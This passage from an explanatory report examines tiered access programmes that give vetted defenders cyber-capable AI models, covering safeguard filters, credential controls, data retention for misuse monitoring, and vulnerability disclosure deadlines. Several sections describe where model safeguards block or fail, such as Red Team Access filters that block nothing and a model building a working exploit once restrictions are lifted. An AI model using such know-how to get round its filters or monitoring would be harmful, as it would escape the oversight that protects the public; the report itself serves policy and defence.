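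| Individuals in the exploit tier | No | Only as exceptions |
| Work for customers | After separate approval of each service | Through a partner programme |

OpenAI published an example for GPT-5.5 that shows what a user gained from its earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The user asked for a demonstration of a known flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. The default model either flagged the chat or declined to write the exploit and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions and rules for detecting attacks instead. With Trusted Access, the model built a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it.

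Even the highest tier had limits. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May, approved defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber to hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks, but OpenAI still blocked some tasks, such as stealing credentials. Attackers often steal credentials, so testers imitating them would have to do that part another way.

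OpenAI's contract is stricter than its entry requirements. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* requires a customer to guarantee that its application is true and to report any material change. The customer may give access only to staff who need it, and may not share its credentials with outsiders or sell the capability without written consent. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects unauthorised use. Separate terms for approved government users prohibit offensive operations and limit contractors to the approved government work.

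If somebody uses a customer's credentials in breach of OpenAI's terms and a third party is harmed, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities to that party, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt. The clause gives a bank a strong reason to protect its credentials, but a two-person software project may be unable to accept it. It may also make companies slower to report a theft, since the report would be evidence against them. An AI developer could keep most of the clause's benefit by capping the liability of customers who report a suspected theft within, say, 24 hours.

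### What the tier test shows about misuse

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on multistage attack exercises from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. It made 50 runs at each setting, five at each of ten challenges. The table shows how many runs the filters blocked at each setting and how many succeeded.

| Setting | Runs blocked | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
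| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

With no safeguards, the model succeeds 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The Red Team result is 68% of 50 runs. Fifty runs can't produce 67.6%, so that figure presumably comes from a larger number. None of the 16 failed Red Team runs hit a cyber block, so the limit was presumably the model's own skill.

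This is fairly good evidence that the Defense Access filters work against a model attempting a whole attack. They cut its success rate from about two in three to about one in twelve, though the exact figure is uncertain. Even if the 50 runs were independent, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 19%. With only ten challenges, all four successes could also have come from a single challenge that the filters happen to miss.

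The 8% success rate is weaker evidence about an approved user who means harm, because a person can do a blocked step by hand or with another tool. A skilled user with Defense Access might therefore get more out of the model than that rate implies. But the model hit more than 11 blocks for each success, and Anthropic would have many chances to notice a user who kept running into blocks.

Filters give little warning of misuse in Red Team Access. They blocked nothing in the 50 runs, so they would neither stop an approved tester who attacked the wrong company nor alert anyone to the attack. No filter could tell an authorised test from a crime by the commands alone, because the difference is whether the target's owner agreed. Public protection in this tier depends mostly on vetting testers beforehand and monitoring them afterwards, and CyScenarioBench tests neither.

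ETV Bharat reports that the results made Anthropic confident that it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results support that confidence for Defense Access, but they mainly show that Red Team Access gives testers nearly everything the model can do.

The test also doesn't measure how often approved users are blocked from doing permitted work, which Anthropic warns may still happen. A filter that blocked every request would have scored better than Defense Access did. A developer that publishes a test like this one should also publish one in which the model attempts 50 ordinary defensive tasks under the same settings.

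### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, to help developers decide what to show outside evaluators, who test models for danger. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the work. Its access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for an attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it helps meaningfully, and "low" that it helps a little or indirectly. The table shows the rows and columns most relevant here.

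| What the outsider gets | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use in real attacks | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Results of safety tests | Not rated | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Permission to read the weights | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
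| Permission to change the weights | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues count the first row, which includes recipients of hosted access, among the least risky overall. The third row fits Meta's experience with its LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta sent the model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

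The authors call their ratings indicative, and two of them need changing for security work. "Use in real attacks" should be rated high under the authors' definition, because giving a recipient a model with few filters deliberately provides attack skill, whereas an evaluator might misuse a model's answers. Accidental exposure also deserves more than a low rating, because a recipient's work produces lists of unfixed flaws, which are more like the safety-test results rated high in the second row.

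Hurel and colleagues also conclude that stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose make every other risk worse, so they treat managing credentials and revoking access as core protections for every kind of outside access. This fits the earlier leak calculation, in which closing a stolen account quickly gave defenders as much extra time as a large cut in the number of recipients.

### Which control stops which leak

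Phishing-resistant sign-in protects against stolen passwords. An employee can be tricked into typing a password and a one-time code into a fake page, but a physical security key or a passkey stored on a device responds only to the genuine site. Anthropic requires this kind of sign-in in the upper tiers and extended the rule to Defense Access from 15 December 2026. OpenAI seems to have acted sooner. According to *Codex CLI in the Post-Password Era* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, individual members of Trusted Access had until 1 June to turn on its Advanced Account Security setting or have their employer attest to an equivalent, or they would lose access. OpenAI says the setting also signs devices out sooner, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen laptop, and alerts users to each login.

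None of that protects an API key, because a program can't tap a security key and anyone with a copy of the API key can use it. Making API keys expire limits the damage. If every key lasts seven days and a thief copies one at a random moment, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average, even if nobody notices. In the earlier example, 200 recipients each lose control of an account at a rate of 0.5% a month. If every loss were a copied key, attackers would have working access for about 0.4 months out of the four, compared with 0.8 months when the developer needs a week to close each account.

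Expiry dates on credentials don't keep out a thief who can also get the replacements. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and took large volumes of data. The stolen tokens included refresh tokens, which are used to get new credentials when the old ones expire.

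A better approach is to eliminate long-lived keys, since they can be stolen. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a system in which the customer's own identity provider confirms a program's identity, and the program receives a short-lived credential for a limited purpose. Anthropic recommends this system to Defense Access customers now that it has ruled out long-lived keys in that tier. Its rules for the upper tiers are inconsistent. The application requirements mention replacing keys every seven days, but the setup instructions require customers to turn keys off, so applicants should plan to work without them.

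Limits on serving customers address the risk that, even without any theft, an approved company's product can pass the model's capability on to people the developer never checked. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for any such product. By December, it had begun to accept applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It still refuses products that customers can prompt freely.

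| Control | Leak it addresses | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Stolen passwords and codes | Misuse by the account's owner |
| Expiring keys | Copied keys | Theft of whatever renews them |
| Caps on users, named teams | Access spreading to colleagues or outlasting a job | Misuse by a named member |
| Limits on serving customers | Access passing to people nobody vetted | Secret resale, unless monitoring finds it |
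| Data retention | Misuse by an approved user, thefts nobody noticed | The first harmful act |

Of these five controls, only retention does much to guard against a dishonest insider, and it is also the one honest customers have most reason to dislike.

### The dispute over retention

Data retention means that the developer keeps a record of what users send to the model and what the model sends back. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the programme, with one exception, so that it can monitor for misuse.

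Security teams have good reasons to object to the developer keeping records of their requests. A penetration tester usually promises a client confidentiality, and the tester's requests may contain the client's source code, a map of its network and a list of unfixed flaws. If the developer keeps all of this, it holds a store of unfixed flaws from many organisations, which a spy agency would want to steal.

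Developers have reason to keep records of conversations because misuse is probably rare, and automatic checks for rare offences tend to raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people have access and ten of them are misusing it. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces about 109 alarms, of which only nine are real. Without a record of the flagged conversations for someone to read, the developer must either ignore the alarms or suspend about 100 honest defenders along with the nine attackers. After a theft, a record also lets the developer see which systems the thief was interested in and warn their owners.

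The exception is for organisations that already had permission to use Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models without retention. They can use the programme's models on the same basis, but only for work on their own systems. Amazon's Bedrock cloud doesn't yet support human review of automated flags, which Anthropic requires by default, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. Other customers have to use another platform or ask for an exemption, even if they are willing to accept monitoring.

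Under Anthropic's proposed compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible organisations would keep the records in cloud storage they control, while safeguards against misuse stayed in place. In October Help Net Security reported that Anthropic expected to offer the arrangement that autumn, but in early December the company was still inviting customers to register their interest.

This would remove the central store of everybody's flaws, but it would also leave the evidence with the customer, which is a problem if the customer is the one misusing the model. The developer could address this by keeping a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the original. The developer couldn't read the conversation from the fingerprint, but it could tell whether a record it later asked to see was complete and unchanged. A customer that refused to produce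 the record, or had deleted it, would lose access.

A developer can also limit the records it keeps. The case for keeping full records is strongest in the tiers where filters block almost nothing. In a tier where filters stop most attacks, the developer could keep only the conversations its checks have flagged and delete the rest within days. It should publish how long it keeps records, who may read them, and whether a government can demand them, because a tester needs this information to get a client's consent.

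Customers sometimes confuse whether a developer keeps their conversations with whether it trains future models on them. OpenAI's account security setting automatically excludes a user's conversations from training. This is useful because a model trained on a company's secrets might repeat them, but excluding a conversation from training doesn't delete it.

### Narrowing and withdrawing access

Both companies keep wide powers to end access. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw it at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It names serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents, or add conditions. Neither company publishes a scale of penalties, so a customer can't tell whether a first mistake would lead to a warning or removal.

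Such wide discretion makes sense in the first hour. If an account suddenly starts probing a hospital's network in another country, the developer shouldn't have to establish who is responsible before it acts. After that, it should treat a stolen account differently from a dishonest customer. A customer whose account was stolen needs new credentials quickly, perhaps within a day, because its own network may be under attack and it has just lost one of its tools. Moving the customer to a lower tier during the investigation would usually be better than cutting it off, as long as the thief is locked out. A developer could write this into its terms, along with a deadline for deciding what happens next.

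Access should also end when a tester changes jobs, a contract runs out, or a team stops using the model and forgets the account, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, regular checks for dormant accounts, and a checklist for each departure. Anthropic issues short-lived credentials for programs, but its rules don't set a date by which customers must prove again that they qualify. An annual renewal would catch a firm that had two certified testers when it applied but no longer has any.

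A recipient that loses access still knows about the flaws it has already found. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require outsiders to destroy data when the arrangement ends, but a dishonest company could keep a copy without anyone knowing. The developer has less to fear from that copy if the recipient had to report each flaw soon after finding it, because the software's maker may have fixed the flaw by the time access ends.

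## From findings to fixes

A duty to report flaws promptly protects the public only if somebody fixes them. During 2026, defenders using AI models found flaws much faster than software makers and volunteers could fix them, so the benefit of early access now depends mostly on what recipients do after the model flags a flaw.

### What recipients owe

A recipient that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it and send customers an update. If the flaw is in somebody else's code, the recipient has to confirm that it is real, judge how urgent it is, report it privately, help with the fix, and publish the details once users have had a chance to protect themselves.

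Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers only flaws Anthropic finds, but most of its rules would suit recipients of early access too. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic labels the report as the work of an AI model and includes a suggested patch if it has one. It usually accepts the maintainer's view of how serious the flaw is. If nobody replies within 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports, a step few human researchers have needed to take.

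Glasswing's published terms required less of recipients. Partners were to share information with one another "to the extent they're able", while Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. According to Quartz, the partners had asked for the rule that kept findings inside the programme until May because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. They can now share findings with maintainers, industry groups and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms.

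These terms don't set a deadline for recipients to report a flaw. A developer could require a report within, say, seven days of confirmation, and could check compliance with a method Anthropic uses for its own findings. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each finding before it reveals the details, so anyone can later confirm that the text hasn't changed. A recipient that filed a hash on the day it confirmed a flaw couldn't claim months later to have just found it. But a recipient could still hide a flaw by filing nothing, so the developer would also need to check its records of how the recipient used the model.

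### Anthropic's open-source figures

The best public record of what happens to flaws after a model finds them comes from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. The other 493 real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. A maintainer who received these findings unchecked would have had to examine about eight, on average, to find five serious flaws.

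Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. (The 530 included 175 that nobody had checked, so they aren't a subset of the 1,094.) Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Anthropic said the number of patches was small because most of the reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

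Anthropic also reported that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have already fixed, which would explain why it is so short when only 14% of reported flaws have been patched. If a developer reports 100 flaws on the same day and maintainers fix 14 of them after an average of two weeks, the average time to patch is two weeks even if the other 86 are still open three months later. The share of all reported flaws that maintainers fix within 30 or 90 days would be more informative.

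The next table compares the totals for flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
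| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still open tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received reports of about 149 flaws a week and patched about 23. At that patching rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

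That overstates the problem somewhat, because some of the unchecked reports are false alarms and maintainers will decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. The two dates also aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so reports probably grew by more than the table suggests. A patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, whether or not anyone has installed it.

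Many flaws are also held up before they reach a maintainer. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest duplicated known flaws. Anthropic says many others are real, but that it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

In October Anthropic offered maintainers a free service that lets them skip the queue by scanning a project and sending the results without human review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were at least as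 good as those written by people. He said a working exploit is especially helpful because it lets an engineer verify the flaw at once.

Skipping the review gets reports out sooner but leaves maintainers to do the checking. Anthropic therefore aims the service at teams that already keep up with verified reports and sets no deadline for unvalidated findings. A developer could ask its recipients to follow the same rule and send unchecked findings only to projects that have agreed to take them.

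Companies that own their code can fix it much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security in public beta, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By November, open-source maintainers had patched less than a third as many from all of Anthropic's reports, although the customers' vulnerabilities may have been less serious. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to who controls the code. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so none of the customers' fixes depended on early access.

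### How much early access helped

Three results from Glasswing's partners offer some evidence that early access helped. Anthropic published all three, using the partners' own counts.

| Result | Comparison | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 | An earlier Anthropic model, on Firefox 148 | All 271 |
| Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | Its team's view that false alarms were rarer than with human testers | Not stated |
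| Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July | None | Not stated |

Mozilla's result is the strongest of these because it counts fixes and has a baseline. But the browser versions differed, and Mozilla may have put more time and money into the second search. A fairer test would run both models on the same version with the same budget. Mozilla could then tell how many of the flaws it would have found without early access.

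The survey behind the 129,000 covered only some partners, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, CNA reported. That could be right if the other partners used the model as heavily, but heavy users may have been more likely to answer. The security company VulnCheck counted about 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered worldwide between January and mid-November 2026, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Many of the flaws the partners found therefore probably never entered a public register, perhaps because they were in private systems, and outsiders can't check them.

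Several critics raised this problem early. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic claimed 88 public advisories but had published details of only 27 fixed flaws. The published details also omitted a FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's first announcement. By November Anthropic had added that flaw and dozens of others, so outsiders can now check much of the open-source record, though they still can't check the partners' total.

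Even an accurate count of flaws wouldn't measure attacks prevented. A fix prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found the flaw and used it, and most flaws may never have interested anyone. Attackers also need very few of the flaws that remain. Suppose an attacker's model would have found ten of a program's flaws, any one of which would be enough to break in. If defenders had already fixed half of the program's flaws at random, the attacker would still almost certainly have one that works. Fixing 90% would reduce the chance to about 65%, and fixing 99% would reduce it to about 10%.

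In this example, most of the protection comes from the last few fixes, so it may be better to finish the work on a few important programs than to fix a tenth of the flaws in thousands. Attacks that need several flaws are different, because fixing one can be enough to stop the attack. Counting flaws rewards spreading the work across many programs, because the first flaws in an unsearched program are the easiest to find.

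A developer could ask recipients for more useful measures:

- The share of serious flaws fixed within 30 and 90 days of the report, with every reported flaw in the total.
- The share of users who have installed each fix.
- The number of fixed flaws that attackers could have found. Researchers could run the best open-weight model on the version of Firefox that still had the 271 flaws. If it found 60 of them, early access had closed at least 60 holes that attackers would soon have been able to find.
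- How often attackers exploit a recipient's software before a fix exists, compared with similar organisations that got access later.

The last measure comes closest to counting the attacks prevented. It requires data from many organisations over a long period, because serious attacks on any one organisation are rare. Recipients may also have had better security to begin with.

### Shorter deadlines

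The 90-day deadline made sense when the person who reported a flaw was probably the only one who knew about it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let people order goods from an online shop without paying. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported it in April and was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet.

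Suppose there were one silent attacker for every ten honest reporters, so that attackers found the flaw once every six weeks on average. The chance that at least one would find it within 90 days would be about 88%. A 30-day deadline would reduce that to 51%, which would still leave the software's users badly exposed. Anand presumably chose a striking case, and attackers would take much longer to rediscover a subtle flaw in an encryption library.

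AI models also make it quicker to turn a patch into an attack, which used to take experienced people days. Anand compared the old and new code after a set of fixes for React, a popular framework for building websites, and had a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help.

In November 2026, two of the most prominent finders of flaws shortened their disclosure deadlines. Project Zero announced its change on 13 November. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team will publish a flaw's details a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline is 90 days for now and will drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Anthropic announced its change three days later. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity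 flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress.

The table gives the day on which full details of a serious flaw become public, counting from the report and ignoring extensions.

| Policy | Patched on day 20 | Never patched |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
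| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | About day 65 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | Day 50 | Day 30 |

Under its new policy, Project Zero will at first keep the details of a quickly fixed flaw secret for longer than it did under the old one. But by 2028, if a maker takes the full 30 days to release a patch, users will have no time to install it before Project Zero publishes the details.

The two organisations disagree about whether users need that extra time. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full details. Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait because it assumes attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they see the patch, and thinks a delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero is probably right about skilled attackers and open-source code, where everyone can read the change. Withholding the details may still slow less capable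 attackers, but that benefit will shrink as better models become freely available.

They also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives makers less time for serious flaws because those do more harm. Project Zero gives every flaw the same time, reasoning that severity doesn't affect how soon an attacker will find it. Both points are true, but the expected harm to users depends on both severity and the chance of discovery, which favours Anthropic's approach. But Project Zero also has a practical reason for its simpler rule. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can't negotiate with makers over each one.

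Vendors who saw Project Zero's plan in advance warned that a strict deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported ahead of more serious ones, or lead some to give up trying. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

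That is much better than Anthropic's 12%, but Project Zero reports far fewer flaws, and only those whose security impact it has demonstrated. Anthropic's reports average only seven or eight per project, but the same maintainers also receive reports from many other people. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports. Volunteers can evidently fix a well-documented flaw within a month, but Silvanovich's figure doesn't show that they could do so for every report they receive.

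A shorter deadline seems reasonable for a flaw that a person has confirmed, especially one reported with a tested patch. Applying it to thousands of unchecked findings would mostly punish maintainers for checks that someone else didn't do. Anthropic's new deadlines exempt unchecked findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic has also given maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day deadline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) is gentler, leaving timelines open-ended by default. That policy predates the 2026 surge in reports, and maintainers with no deadline may leave OpenAI's reports until last.

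Organisations that install patches have to work faster too. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that monthly patching is now slower than disclosure. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing software within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. For other flaws, it suggests starting with those that attackers are known to be using, then ranking the rest by EPSS, a public score that estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. In June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced fixed patching deadlines with a risk score, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

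### Bounties when reports are cheap

Bug bounties depend on reports taking skill and effort to write, which discourages people from sending worthless ones. AI models have removed most of the effort. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving too many poor AI-written reports.

For example, suppose someone spends $100 on a model that writes 100 reports, and two of them earn $500 each. The reporter makes a $900 profit. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend 98 hours on worthless reports. Better models may reduce false reports, but they also increase duplicates. In Anand's case, a bounty that paid only the first finder would have left ten people unpaid, and the shop's staff would still have had eleven reports to read.

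A programme could require each report to include a test that triggers the flaw automatically, so that staff no longer have to read reports whose tests fail. It could also invite only people with a good record, or pay more for a tested patch than for the flaw. A project that lacks the resources for any of this can stop paying for reports but still accept them privately and promise not to sue the people who send them.

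Early access could worsen the flood of reports if recipients use a restricted model to collect bounties in bulk. A developer needn't forbid recipients from collecting bounties, since the payments may be an independent researcher's main income. But the developer could require recipients to reproduce each flaw themselves before claiming a bounty, and count repeated false reports against them when they ask to renew their access.

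### Paying for repairs

Most of the money Anthropic has promised pays for running its models. It has committed up to $135 million in credits and $4 million in direct donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic therefore offered up to about $34 in credits for every dollar in cash, even though it identified human labour as the bottleneck.

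If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, $4 million pays for 20 engineers for a year, but Anthropic's reports cover 680 projects. Credits can replace some of that labour. Anthropic wants the $35 million in credits it added in August to pay for patching live flaws, automating repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. But somebody still has to review an automatic patch before millions of people install it. A faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world in 2024. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities over 10% of the time.

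CSIS, an American think tank, wants Congress to fund work on open-source software, small businesses and local utilities, and wants companies to contribute tools and expertise. There is a good case for public money because everyone who uses a free library benefits from its repair, but few of them pay for it. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that one shared effort, Akrites, launched in mid-2026. It is meant to handle disclosures at the scale AI produces, and Anthropic supports it. Maintainers and manufacturers in Europe have had more paperwork since 11 September, when the EU's new duties to report vulnerabilities took effect (TNW, 2026).

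A developer could also require large recipients to pay for an hour of a maintainer's time with each flaw they report in free software. A bank with a big scanning budget would then have a reason to send only the findings that mattered.

### Ee and Kraprayoon's plan

Even with enough money for patches, many organisations couldn't install them quickly or use AI tools to protect themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed programme for these organisations, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. They call its three stages triage, translation and distribution.

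Triage means deciding which defenders to help first. It would start with energy, water, transport and communications, because the US government's definition of "critical infrastructure" is too broad to set priorities and even includes shopping malls. Software that many sectors share would also get priority, followed by hardware. Hardware flaws are rare, but the equipment may stay in use for decades, so defenders need time to prepare workarounds.

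Translation means turning a model into a tool that a water company can use. National laboratories would build digital copies of control systems so that engineers could test the tools without risking a real plant. Security vendors and operators would then improve the tools together, and the tools would gain autonomy only as they proved reliable. Besides tools for finding flaws, Ee and Kraprayoon want tools for patching, tracking equipment and settings, and sorting alerts, which all help defenders more than attackers. Vendors have little reason to build products for a small and fragmented market, so the government could fund this work or promise to buy tools that meet a set standard.

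One proposal for distribution is to send engineers to work inside hospitals, ports and utilities, perhaps through a national service programme. Banks and pension funds might help pay, because they would lose heavily if the software they depend on failed. Allied countries would need these engineers as well as early access to the models.

The plan addresses a weakness in both Glasswing and OpenAI's programme, which were much better at giving out models than at helping people use them. But it does less for the maintainers in Anthropic's figures, who have to write patches before hospitals can install them. An engineer posted to a hospital can't write a patch for software the hospital doesn't control, so a government that adopted the plan would need to send some of its engineers to open-source projects and equipment makers.

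Time is the other difficulty. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag by about eight months, and they acknowledge that training skilled staff could take years. They give no budget or timetable, and a new national service would almost certainly arrive after the first head start had ended. To move faster, a government could begin with the security and cloud providers that hospitals and utilities already use.
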